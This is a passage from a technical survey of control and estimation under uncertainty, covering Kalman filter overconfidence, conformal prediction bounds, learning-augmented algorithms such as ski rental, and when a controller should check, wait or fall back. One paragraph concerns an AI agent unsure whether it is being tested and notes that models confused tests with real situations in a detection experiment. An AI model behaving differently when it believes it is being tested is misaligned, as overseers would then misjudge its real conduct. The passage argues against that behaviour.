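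A filter's surprises, the differences between its predictions and the sensor readings, can be as large on average as it expects even when it misjudges its own error. For example, if a filter assumes a disturbance variance of 0.29 when the true value is 1, and a sensor variance of 5.78 when the true value is 4, its average squared surprise divided by the variance it predicts is almost 1. Yet it reports an error variance of 1.16 when the true one is 2.22. The two mistakes cancel in the average, but they give successive surprises a correlation of about 0.25, where a correct filter has none. A constant sensor bias is harder to find, because once it has passed into the estimate, predictions and readings are off by the same amount and the surprises look normal. Comparing the estimates with the true state would be a direct test, but *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) points out that the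 true state is often unavailable.

Overconfidence can make a filter ignore good measurements. The filter gives a new reading the weight *M*/(*M* + *V*), where *M* is the filter's reported variance and *V* is the variance of the sensor noise. This weight is close to zero when *M* is far too small. Many systems also discard any reading whose surprise is too many standard deviations from zero. Suppose that the reported error and the sensor noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate is wrong by 1. The expected standard deviation of the surprise is 0.14, so an accurate reading produces a surprise of about 7 standard deviations. A filter with a cut-off of 5 discards that reading, which would have corrected the estimate. A lunar lander rejected a working sensor in much this way.

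A filter can report too small a variance when it treats distance as a straight-line function of position. *On Underweighting Lidar Measurements* (Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop, 2009) gives the example of two spacecraft 1 kilometre apart. Their relative position is uncertain by about 22 metres in each direction, and a laser measures the distance between them to within 0.1 metres. A sideways offset of 22 metres changes that distance by about 0.25 metres. The standard filter ignores this curvature and reports a variance of 0.01 square metres along the line between the craft. Including the curvature gives about 0.26. (The paper prints 1.008, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The actual standard deviation is therefore about five times the reported one.

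Zanetti and colleagues also simulated a laser that lost its target for four minutes at a distance of 50 metres. When the readings resumed, the reported uncertainty fell faster than the error, and the filter rejected the next reading because the surprise was more than five times its expected standard deviation. Their remedy, underweighting, adds a share of the estimate's variance to the expected variance of the surprise. Each reading then gets less weight, and the reported uncertainty falls more slowly. The Space Shuttle's filter added 20 per cent of the estimate's variance whenever its position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres.

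In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) warn that a filter can also understate its error when it takes its input from another filter, as engineers often arrange, because it treats the errors in successive inputs as independent. If ten successive inputs shared the same error, the second filter would report about a third of the true spread. When a filter has started to reject good readings but its estimate is probably still sound, they suggest resetting the variance and keeping the estimate. They also advise keeping a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered.

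The rejection rule can also distort the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that surprises from accepted readings are too small on average even when the filter is perfect. For a single sensor and a cut-off that keeps 95 per cent of valid readings, the average is 0.76 instead of 1. An automatic tuning rule would treat this low average as a sign that the assumed noise is too high and reduce it, which narrows the cut-off and makes the next batch of accepted surprises smaller still. If the distribution of true surprises stays the same and the rule rescales their expected variance after every batch, the filter ends up rejecting about 18 per cent of valid readings. The paper corrects the average by dividing it by the factor that the cut-off implies, here 0.76. Another option is to include the rejected readings in the test, but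 this also lets in faulty ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires no model of the noise. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Fix the forecaster and collect *N* past cases that played no part in its training.
2. Calculate the size of the forecast error in each case.
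3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure probability α, use the *k*th smallest error as the bound, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With *N* = 99 past errors and a target of 90 per cent, *k* is 90. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. This holds for any shape of error distribution. If *k* is larger than *N*, the method gives no finite bound, so a 90 per cent target needs at least nine past errors.

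Bounding the error at several future steps at once takes more data. Suppose a controller needs bounds on the next 20 steps that all hold together with a probability of 95 per cent. Splitting the 5 per cent equally allows each step a failure probability of 0.25 per cent, so *N* + 1 must be at least 400. With the minimum of 399 past runs, the bound for each step is the largest error seen at that step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the split by recording only the largest error in each run, so 19 runs are enough. The drawback is that the same bound applies to every step, including early ones, where the errors are usually small.

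The guarantee holds only on average, across both the conditions in which the forecaster works and the possible lists of past errors. A bound that always holds in mild weather and always fails in heatwaves meets a 90 per cent target if one day in ten is a heatwave. With 99 past errors, the bound's true success rate varies from list to list with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. To be 95 per cent confident of a success rate of at least 90 per cent, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a higher percentile, about the 94th with 1,000 past runs. With 99 runs, their formula gives no bound.

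All of this assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that past and future cases could be swapped without changing their statistics. A closed loop can easily break this assumption. Suppose the hall's operators calculate a small bound and therefore order less cooling. The hall runs warmer and the server fans speed up, so the next errors come from conditions that the list doesn't cover.

### Adjusting the bound during operation

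Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability and let the bound respond to its own failures. The method keeps a working failure probability α(*t*), uses it to choose the percentile, and updates it after each outcome:

α(*t*+1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − miss(*t*)).

Here miss(*t*) is 1 if the true value was outside the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target α of 0.1 and their γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α(*t*) by 0.0045, which widens the next bound. A success raises α(*t*) by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

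For any sequence of data, even if the controller causes the shift, the share of misses over *T* steps differs from α by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*) when α(*t*) starts at 0.1. This limit tightens slowly. After 1,000 steps, it guarantees only that misses are below about 28 per cent, and after 10,000 steps that they are between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent. A larger γ would tighten the limit faster but make the bound on the estimate's error fluctuate more.

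Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. Its success rate over two-year windows stayed near 90 per cent, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They presented results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed bound failed clearly on them, so the results are better evidence of what adaptation can achieve than of how often it is needed.

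*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this average over time as a weaker guarantee, and the difference matters for control. Starting from 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before α(*t*) drops below zero, and a vehicle may crash during those misses. The bound then becomes infinite, which protects the average but gives the controller no information, so the controller would need a fallback action. The method also needs feedback on whether each estimate was right, so it suits a load forecast better than an agent's guess about whether it is being tested.

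### When the bound changes the behaviour it describes

In 2023, Lindemann and colleagues proposed combining conformal bounds with a motion planner for a vehicle among pedestrians. Their method predicts each pedestrian's path and uses past forecast errors to set a radius around each predicted position. The planner keeps the vehicle outside that radius plus a fixed safety distance. If the radius is 0.5 metres and the safety distance 0.8, the vehicle stays at least 1.3 metres from every predicted position. The guarantee holds if the pedestrians ignore the vehicle. If they react to it, changing the radius changes the vehicle's path, which changes the pedestrians' movements and the forecast errors, and therefore the correct radius.

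Shifts can also have causes outside the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers changes in traffic density and visibility, which would happen whatever the vehicle did. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers shifts that the controller causes, which it calls "endogenous distribution shifts", and looks for a safety margin that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. A procedure that finds such a margin by trial may be unsafe until it reaches it.

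Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, who include Lindemann, add an allowance before each change of policy. They start with a radius *r* large enough to be safe, run the vehicle many times and calculate the conformal bound *q* from the new errors. Let κ be the most by which the errors can grow for each unit of change in the radius. The next radius must then be at least *q* + κ × (change in radius). When *q* is smaller than *r*, the smallest radius that satisfies this is

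(*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ).

With an old radius *r* of 2 metres, a new error *q* of 1 metre and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 metres, whereas simple recalculation would reduce it to 1 metre immediately. If the new errors are larger than the old radius, the formula becomes (*q* − κ*r*)/(1 − κ), which works only if κ is below 1. This means the reaction to a change must be smaller than the change, as in the small-gain theorem. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one-third.

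In the paper's simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the forecaster deliberately left out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. A bound calculated once, with no reaction from the pedestrian, had a radius of about 0.54 in the simulation's distance units and almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. A bound recalculated every round without the allowance also failed almost completely in the early rounds, but recovered when the radius stopped changing. With the allowance, the bound met its 90 per cent target throughout, and the radius settled near 0.78.

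A second simulation, with six quadcopters, is weaker evidence for the allowance. Every method avoided all collisions, because the other aircraft had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and hardly changed their behaviour. However, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, even though κ was 0.6, above the limit for the convergence proof. Finding κ would be the hard part on a real street, since nobody has proven a limit on how strongly a pedestrian reacts to a car.

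*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead gives more weight to past cases that the new policy makes more likely. This needs no limit on anyone's reactions, but weighting cannot supply cases missing from the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the allowance method to teams of agents that share the calculation. It also notes that a related scheme that recalculates repeatedly has been proven to converge, but not to hold after each update.

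### What each bound needs

| Bound | What it assumes | What it delivers | What an agent can check while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case set | Every disturbance and sensor error stays within its stated limit, and the model is right | The error is always inside the set | Whether each reading fits the predicted set; a misfit proves an assumption false, but a fit proves nothing |
| Filter variance | Right model and variances, linear system, Gaussian noise | A stated probability at every step | The size and correlation of surprises, allowing for rejected readings; a constant sensor bias can stay hidden |
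| Conformal bound | Past and new cases are exchangeable | A stated probability, averaged over conditions | The share of misses, if true values become known; whether the policy has changed since the data were collected |
| Conformal bound with an allowance | A safe starting radius and a known limit on reactions to a policy change | A stated probability in each round, with stated confidence | Whether errors grew by more than the allowance after a change |
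| Adaptive conformal bound | The system learns of every miss | A long-run share of misses | The recent share of misses, and whether the bound has become infinite |

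## Rules for acting on a forecast of unknown accuracy

A controller may have a forecast but no error bound it can rely on. Suppose that the hall's forecast load for the next hour is 100 kW, and that the forecaster sometimes misses a large computing job, in which case the load is 120 kW. With the prices used so far, three possible orders compare as follows:

| Order (kW) | Cost if the load is 100 kW | Cost if the load is 120 kW |
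|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 180 |
| 118 | 18 | 18 |
| 120 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that minimises expected cost needs the probability *p* that the forecast is wrong. Ordering 100 kW costs 180*p* on average, and ordering 120 kW costs 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 10 per cent, so the agent orders 100 kW when *p* is lower and 120 kW when it is higher. An agent that minimises its worst-case cost orders 118 kW whatever the probability, because any other order could cost more than 18.

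### Probabilities, sets of probabilities and regret

Minimising expected loss is a case of expected-utility theory, which recommends the action with the best probability-weighted result. The main objection is that the agent may have no good reason to choose any particular probability *p* that the forecast is wrong. Leonard Savage replied in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions already chooses as if they had a probability for every event. This gives the agent some *p*, but it doesn't make *p* match how often the forecast fails. To estimate that rate, the agent needs a record of past forecasts, which may be short. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent if 1 of the last 20 forecasts was wrong, and from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent if 50 of the last 1,000 were wrong.

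Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such an agent should keep a set of probabilities and choose the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest, a rule called maxmin expected utility. In the hall, the agent orders 100 kW if the whole set is below 10 per cent, 120 kW if the whole set is above, and 118 kW if the set includes values on both sides. Using the two intervals above as sets, it orders 118 kW after the short record and 100 kW after the long one. It therefore departs from minimising expected cost only while the evidence is insufficient to show which side of the threshold the failure rate is on.

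Critics of the maxmin rule call it over-cautious. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, the agent with the short record pays 18 units an hour, when ordering 100 kW would cost 9 on average. Defenders can answer that ordering 100 kW would cost 45 if the rate were 25 per cent, so the extra 9 units insure against that loss and disappear as the record grows. This reply is weaker when the set comes from engineering limits, which more data may not narrow. Alghouass, Balkanski and colleagues (2026), in *A Consistency–Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization*, point out that planners often choose such sets to cover rare disruptions, even when forecasts or past data make another outcome much more plausible.

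The maxmin rule can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent knows that the forecast fails 8 per cent of the time. A lamp on the power meter is lit half the time, and the agent doesn't know whether it is related to the failures. Before seeing the lamp, the agent's best plan is to order 100 kW whether or not it is lit, at an expected cost of 14.4. Once the agent sees the lamp lit, the failure probability could be anything from 0 to 16 per cent, because all the failures might happen while the lamp is lit, or none. Planning for the worst case, the agent now orders 118 kW, at a cost of 18. It would do the same if the lamp were off. The agent would therefore accept up to 3.6 units of extra cost to avoid seeing the lamp, even though it could ignore the lamp and keep to its plan.

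One remedy is to commit to the plan in advance. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes this consistency part of how the agent learns. They designed it for agents that, like Demski and Garrabrant's embedded robot, have an environment too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest unspecified, and the agent maximises its expected utility in the worst case the hypothesis allows. When the agent observes something, it also keeps track of how well its plan would have done, under each probability distribution, if it had observed something else.

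In the lamp example, the agent sees the lamp lit and adds the expected cost of ordering 100 kW with the lamp off. If it also orders 100 kW now, the total is 14.4 regardless of how the failures are divided between lit and unlit hours. If it orders 118 kW, the total could be 23.4, because all the failures might happen when the lamp is off. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. One objection is that its choice now depends on events it knows did not happen, but without this dependence it would change its plan. The theory still judges actions by their worst case, so it can be too cautious. Somebody also has to choose the set of hypotheses.

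Minimax regret, which Savage also proposed, compares each action's cost with that of the best action in the same condition. So far, the hall's costs have covered only waste and shortfall, so the best action always cost zero and regret equalled cost. Suppose the bill instead covers all the electricity ordered, at 1 unit per kW, plus 10 units per kW of shortfall. This leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Ordering 120 kW then costs 120 units at either load, while ordering 118 kW costs 118 or 138. An agent that minimises its worst-case bill switches to 120 kW, but one that minimises its worst-case regret still orders 118 kW.

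The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the chillers have only two settings, 100 and 120 kW, with highest regrets of 180 and 20, so the agent picks 120. Another company then offers a contract that earns 170 units if the load is 100 kW and costs 400 if it is 120 kW. The agent rejects the contract because its highest regret is 400. But the offer raises the 120 kW setting's highest regret to 190, above the 100 kW setting's 180, so the agent switches to 100 kW. This weakness matters less for a controller whose hardware fixes its options.

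### Consistency and robustness

Regret subtracts the best possible cost, while the two measures introduced earlier, consistency and robustness, divide by it. Let *x* be the true condition, *y* the forecast, ALG(*x*, *y*) the cost of the rule and OPT(*x*) the lowest possible cost. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define

- consistency as the largest value of ALG(*x*, *x*)/OPT(*x*) over all *x*;
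- robustness as the largest value of ALG(*x*, *y*)/OPT(*x*) over all *x* and *y*.

In the hall, when the bill includes all electricity, ordering 100 kW gives a ratio of 1 if the forecast is right and 2.5 if the load is 120 kW. Ordering 110 kW gives ratios of 1.1 and 1.75, respectively. Ordering about 117.6 kW gives 1.18 in both cases, which is the smallest possible worst-case ratio. Calculating these ratios requires no probabilities, but the ratios alone don't determine which order is best, so the operator has to decide how much protection to buy.

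The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for *b* units, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for *b* − 1 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the lowest possible amount. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) first considers a skier who simply follows a forecast, buying on the first day if it is at least *b* days and otherwise renting throughout. If the forecast is exact, the skier pays the lowest possible amount. But if *b* is 100, the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 units in rent instead of 100 to buy, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

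Their remedy uses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least *b* days, the skier buys at the start of day λ*b*. If it is shorter, the skier buys at the start of day *b*/λ (both rounded up). The guarantees follow from four cases:

1. The forecast is long and right. The skier pays at most λ*b* in rent and *b* for the skis, when the best possible cost is *b*. The ratio is at most 1 + λ.
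2. The forecast is long and wrong. The worst season ends on the day the skier buys. The skier has paid about *b* + λ*b*, when renting would have cost λ*b*. The ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ.
3. The forecast is short and right. The skier rents throughout, which is the best choice.
4. The forecast is short and wrong. In the worst case, the skier rents until day *b*/λ and then buys, when buying at once would have cost *b*. The ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

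The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. These are 1.5 and 3 with λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 with λ = 0.1, so the last small gains in consistency greatly worsen robustness. Choosing the day of purchase at random improves the trade-off. For a robustness of about 3, it lowers the consistency from 1.5 to 1.22, averaged over the random choice, provided that the season does not depend on that choice.

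Kumar and colleagues simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days with *b* = 100 and normally distributed forecast errors. The deterministic rule with λ = 0.5 had a lower average ratio than the best randomised rule without forecasts until the standard deviation of the errors reached 200 days. The errors were unbiased, so the simulation doesn't show how the average would change if the forecasts were usually too low.

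Language-model agents may have to choose between trying a task again and handing it to a person, and they often underestimate how much work remains. Suppose each further attempt costs 1 unit and handing the task to a person, who will finish it, costs 10. With λ = 0.5, an agent that expects to need at least 10 attempts should hand over the task before the fifth, and one that expects to need fewer should hand it over before the twentieth. The agent's total cost is then at most three times the lowest possible, however badly it misjudges the number of attempts needed.

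### When a tiny error removes the benefit

Real forecasts are usually neither exact nor as wrong as possible. With such forecasts, two rules with the same consistency and robustness can perform very differently. Benomar and Perchet call a rule brittle if arbitrarily small forecast errors can raise its ratio as high as its robustness.

One example is a search along a line, such as a robot looking for a leak in a long pipe without knowing which way to go. Without a forecast, the robot can go a short distance one way, return, go twice as far the other way, and keep doubling. It then travels at most nine times the distance to the leak. With a forecast, it can scale its turning points so that one of them falls on the forecast position. The best trade-off for this doubling search is a consistency of 3 and a robustness of 9, which means the robot travels at most three times the distance to the leak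 if the forecast is correct and at most nine times if it is wrong.

If both the forecast and the leak are at 1,000 metres, the robot travels about 3,000 metres. If the leak is at 1,001 metres, the robot turns round one metre short of it, goes back, searches 2,000 metres the other way and returns, travelling about 9,000 metres in total. This error of 0.1 per cent removes the whole benefit of the forecast. Overestimating the distance does little harm. With a forecast of 1,100 metres and a leak at 1,000, the robot travels about 3,200 metres.

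Benomar and Perchet's remedy is to multiply the forecast by a random factor above 1, whose average size is set by a number ρ. In the doubling search, this raises the consistency from 3 to at most 3 + 2ρ and leaves the robustness at 9. With ρ = 0.5, the average ratio is at most 4.24 for a leak 1 per cent beyond the forecast. A fixed overshoot of 10 per cent would give a ratio of at most 3.2 for leaks up to 10 per cent beyond the forecast, but the ratio would rise abruptly for leaks just past that range.

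Some problems have no rule that is both optimal and smooth. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) discusses one-way trading, in which a trader sells an asset in parts as prices arrive. In this problem, any rule with an optimal trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle, a result that Benomar and Perchet credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues. In ski rental, by contrast, the rule of Kumar and colleagues with λ = 0.5 has a ratio of at most 1.5 + 2 × (forecast error)/OPT, so small errors do little harm. Benomar and Perchet show that ski-rental rules with the same optimal trade-off can differ in smoothness, and that the smoothest perform worse on average.

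A forecast can also be a probability distribution. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, take the buying day that would be best if the distribution were right and delay the purchase by √*b* days, where *b* is the purchase price. If *b* = 100, the delay is 10 days and costs at most 10 units. Without the delay, the skier could pay 100 units for one day's use if the season outlasts the forecast by a single day. The delay means the season has to outlast the forecast by about 10 days before this happens, so the loss is roughly 10 units per day of forecast error. They add a cut-off for distributions with a long, unlikely tail, which keeps the extra cost within a constant times *b* log *b* however wrong the forecast is. They also prove that any algorithm with an extra cost of order √*b* when the forecast is exact must have a worst-case extra cost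 of at least order *b* log *b*.

Other problems allow no good trade-off between following the forecast and guarding against its errors. Alghouass and colleagues study a planner that must assign jobs to machines before it knows how long they will take. They compare each schedule with the best one for the forecast and the best one for the worst case. If job times can vary independently within fixed limits and the machines differ only in speed, the planner can stay within twice the best possible value on both measures. If each machine suits different jobs, no fixed factor can be guaranteed on both. Suppose a job is forecast to take 1 hour on machine A but might take 10,000, and always takes 100 hours on machine B. In the worst case, choosing A takes 100 times as long as choosing B, but if the forecast is right, choosing B takes 100 times as long as choosing A. With longer job times, both ratios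 can be made arbitrarily large.

### Blending a forecast with a cautious controller

The same two measures apply to control loops. In *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that has an exact model of a linear system, measures the system's state, and receives forecasts of disturbances.

Li and colleagues start with a rule that follows the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold and then ignores them for good. The rule has a consistency of exactly 1, and over a long run its robustness is nearly the best that a controller without forecasts can achieve. But the proof uses an arbitrarily small threshold, so the rule stops using the forecasts after the first slight error. Li and colleagues call this unsatisfying because the rule improves on ignoring the forecasts only if the forecasts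 are perfect.

Their main proposal, λ-confident control, adds part of the forecast correction to the usual response. (Here λ = 1 means full trust. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) also warns that its λ runs in the opposite direction to that of Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina.) Take the earlier system with exact readings, *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*, and the penalty *x*² + *u*². Let *w* be a steady push of 1 degree per step from an open door, and let *ŵ* be the controller's forecast of it. The rule becomes

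*u* = −0.618*x* − λ*ŵ*.

The first term responds to the measured deviation, as before, and the second cancels a share λ of the forecast push. In the long run, the lowest possible cost is 1 per step, and the rule's cost is 1 + 2.618(1 − λ*ŵ*)².

| Trust λ | Forecast right (*ŵ* = 1) | Wrong direction (*ŵ* = −1) | Ten times too large (*ŵ* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.89 | 42.9 |
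| 1 | 1.00 | 11.5 | 213 |

When a forecast is correct, the extra control cost is proportional to (1 − λ)², where λ is the trust placed in the forecast, so setting λ to 0.5 gives most of the forecast's benefit. But for any fixed λ above 0, a large enough forecast error can make the cost arbitrarily high.

Li and colleagues therefore adjust λ during operation. After each step, the controller compares the corrections it derived from past forecasts with those that would have suited the actual disturbances, and sets λ to the multiple of the forecasts that would have fitted best. If a forecast is always ten times too large, λ moves to 0.1, and the controller then cancels the right amount of the disturbance. If a forecast is in the wrong direction, the best multiple is negative, but the guarantee assumes that λ stays between 0 and 1, and at 0 the controller ignores the forecast.

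With this adjustment, the bound on the cost ratio levels off as the forecast error grows. Another term in the bound increases with how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, and according to the paper, the bound is not tight when this variation is high. In simulations of a robot following an unknown path and of batteries at a car-charging station, the ratio stayed close to that of the best fixed λ, chosen with hindsight, for both small and large errors. The controller also worked for a cart balancing a pole, although it used a linear model of a nonlinear system. The only real data were one day's charging records, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often real forecasts have errors that the method handles badly.

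### Learning how far to trust the forecast

Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, extended the idea to nonlinear systems with limits on their states and actions. Besides the forecasts, the controller has default values, such as zero disturbance. At each step it does the following:

1. It looks back at the forecast it received *k* steps ago, where *k* is how far ahead each forecast reaches. Only now does it know all the true values that the forecast covered.
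2. It calculates whether more or less trust would have reduced the error of the blended forecast, and how steeply.
3. It takes the λ it used *k* steps ago and moves it in that direction by an amount proportional to the steepness, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. It blends λ parts of the new forecast with 1 − λ parts of the default values, plans with the blend, and carries out the first action.

Trust in the forecast, λ, falls faster than it recovers because the size of each change in λ depends on the size of the error. Suppose each forecast covers one step, the true disturbance is 1, the default is 0 and the controller starts at λ = 1. With Li's step size of 0.05, one forecast that is too high by 4 reduces λ to 0. If every later forecast is exact, λ reaches 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten.

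Li tested the method on a simulated robot over 200 steps. The forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds of the run, but in the middle third an attack introduced large errors in two of every five steps. A standard predictive controller that fully trusted the forecasts became unstable. The new method's trust parameter, λ, fell to nearly zero during the attack, and its total cost was lower than that of the other three controllers, including one that never used forecasts. On a simulated nonlinear arm, the method also had smaller cost peaks than the controllers it was compared with. The attack followed a fixed schedule, and an attacker who waited for λ to recover before each new error would be a harder test.

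The bound on the cost ratio has an error term of the form *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the total squared error of the forecasts and *b* is that of the defaults. This term never exceeds the smaller of *a* and *b*. For example, if *a* is 100 and *b* is 9, it is 8.3. The penalty for learning λ grows with √(*Tk*) over *T* steps, so the penalty per step is about a tenth as large in a run 100 times as long. The guarantee is therefore weak for a short task.

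The proof that the system stays within its limits assumes that an action that respects the limits for one possible value of the unknown conditions respects them for every possible value. The guarantee holds for every λ because of this assumption, which many systems do not satisfy. For example, if the forecast predicts that a pedestrian will step left and the default is that they will step right, a blend puts them in the middle, and a path planned around the middle may hit them. The paper also calls its bound tight for linear systems, but its proof of the lower bound considers only controllers that blend forecasts in this way, so another kind of controller might do better.

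### What a check is worth

The controllers above learn from whatever information reaches them, but a controller may also be able to pay for more, for example by asking an operator whether a large job is due. In the choice between 100 and 120 kW, a perfect check reduces the cost to zero, so it is worth the expected cost without the check, which is the smaller of 180*p* and 20(1 − *p*). The last column of the table is for a check that is right 90 per cent of the time.

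| Chance that the forecast is wrong | Value of a perfect check | Value of a 90% reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 9 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 18 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |

A check has value only if some answer would change the agent's action. A perfect check is worth most when the probability that the load is 120 kW is 10 per cent, where the agent is indifferent between its options. It is worth less at 50 per cent, although the agent is most uncertain about the load there. The less reliable check is worth nothing at 50 per cent, because the agent would order 120 kW without it, and a reassuring answer still leaves a 10 per cent chance that the load is 120 kW, which gives the agent no reason to change its order. It is also worth nothing at 1 per cent, because an alarm raises the probability only to 8 per cent, which is still below the threshold.

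These values are for an agent that minimises expected cost. For an agent that minimises its worst-case cost, a perfect check is worth 18 units however reliable the forecast is. The calculation also assumes that the check's errors are independent of the forecast's. If the operator reads the same faulty meter that the forecast relies on, the operator's agreement with the forecast adds no information.

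### Acting partly to learn

Sometimes a controller can get information only by choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. Alexander Feldbaum named this *dual control* around 1960. The earlier example, in which an input *u* reduces the controller's uncertainty about an unknown constant θ from *P* to *P*/(1 + *Pu*²), shows when this is worthwhile.

Suppose the best input for today's purposes is 0, so that any other input costs *u*². The controller will then use its estimate of θ for *n* more steps, each of which costs as much as the remaining variance, and it will learn nothing more on the way. The total cost is

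*u*² + *nP*/(1 + *Pu*²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + *Pu*² = *P*√*n*. If *P*√*n* is 1 or less, it is best not to experiment. With *P* = 1 and *n* = 4, the best input is 1, which lowers the total from 4 to 3. With *n* = 100, the best input is 3, which lowers the total from 100 to 19. Experiments are therefore most useful when the controller's estimate is very uncertain and the result will be used for a long time, as long as the experiment is safe.

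### Waiting, asking and falling back

While the controller waits for an answer, the hall keeps running on its present order. An operator's answer that arrives after a fraction *f* of the hour can improve only the remaining 1 − *f*. With a 10 per cent chance of error, a perfect answer after 30 minutes is worth 9 units, compared with 18 for an immediate one. Waiting is worth nothing if the doubt comes from pure chance or if no answer would change the order.

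The controller also has to decide while its fallback action can still work. If the servers would overheat 10 minutes after a cooling failure and the chillers need 4 minutes to reach full power, the controller has at most 6 minutes to decide. One self-driving car delayed braking while its software reconsidered what was ahead, which left it less time to stop. The latest safe moment to fall back is an estimate, so it needs a margin too.

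Let *p* be the probability that the estimate is wrong, *F* the loss from falling back instead of operating normally, and *D* the damage that falling back would prevent if the estimate is wrong. Falling back is better on average when *p* is above *F*/*D*. If full cooling wastes 20 units and prevents damage of 5,000, the threshold is 0.4 per cent. The agent can decide without an accurate value of *p*, because it only has to know which side of the threshold *p* is on. If nobody can show that *p* is below 0.4 per cent, full cooling is a small loss to accept for protection against a much larger one.

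The same reasoning applies to an agent that is unsure whether it is in a test. Treating a test as real may waste a little effort, while treating a real situation as a test may do serious harm. If the harm is 1,000 times the wasted effort, the agent should act as if the situation is real unless the probability that it is real is below about 0.1 per cent. Models often confused the two in the earlier detection experiment, so an agent would rarely be justified in being that confident that it is in a test.

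Sometimes no action is safe in every condition the agent considers possible. Full cooling, for example, is not a safe fallback if it could make water condense on the servers. The agent can then look for the action that does the least harm in the worst case, or for one that delays harm long enough to find out which condition holds. Simchowitz and colleagues' systems A and B illustrate the second option, although doing nothing would be safe in both. The compromise response of −0.25 multiplies the deviation in *x*₁ by 1.15 in system A and by −1.15 in system B. If the noise is much smaller than the deviation, the controller can tell from the sign of the next reading which system it is in and switch to the right response before much harm is done. This approach fails if the first wrong action can be fatal, and the important decision is then the earlier one of whether to put the system in that position.

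### What a proof can establish about a real system

A competitive ratio compares a rule with the best possible plan, not with a standard of safety. If even the best possible plan for a vehicle ends in a collision, so does a rule with a ratio of 1. The ratio is also the same for an increase in cost from 1 unit to 3 as for one from 1 million to 3 million. A proven competitive ratio therefore supports a claim about safety only if the cost function includes every serious harm, at a suitable weight.

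Many of the guarantees also leave out their constants. Cui and Dinitz show that the loss grows no faster than *b* log *b*, but not what it is for a particular *b*. The bounds of Li and colleagues contain a constant that depends on the system. Such results can show that one method will beat another once a problem is large enough, but an engineer has to run the system or a simulation to find out whether a given problem is that large.

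Doubt about a proof's assumptions can matter more than the limit the proof establishes. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, and the designer is 99 per cent sure of its assumptions. The total chance of failure could still be about 1 per cent, because the proof gives no limit if the assumptions are false. Tightening the limit to one in a billion would hardly change that figure, but better evidence for the assumptions could reduce it. For instance, λ-confident control requires an exact model of how the controller's actions affect the state, and Doyle's example shows that a very small error in such a model can destabilise an optimal loop.

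If no rule can guarantee a constant trade-off for a simple scheduling problem, none can for a larger class of problems that includes it. A particular factory may still never encounter the cases that make the guarantee impossible, but only its records can show how often it comes close.

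## Experiments with learned perception and learned models of the environment

Researchers know the true state in a simulator, so they can measure how fast a vision system's error grows as camera images differ from its training images, and which of an environment model's mistakes change a plan. The proofs don't establish either. Nearly all the experiments in this section are simulations, but one study also included runs on a physical robot.

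### A controller designed around a measured camera error

To use the condition *GS* < 1, an engineer needs a value for *S*, the slope of the camera's error. Dean and colleagues estimate it and then limit the loop's amplification *G* as follows:

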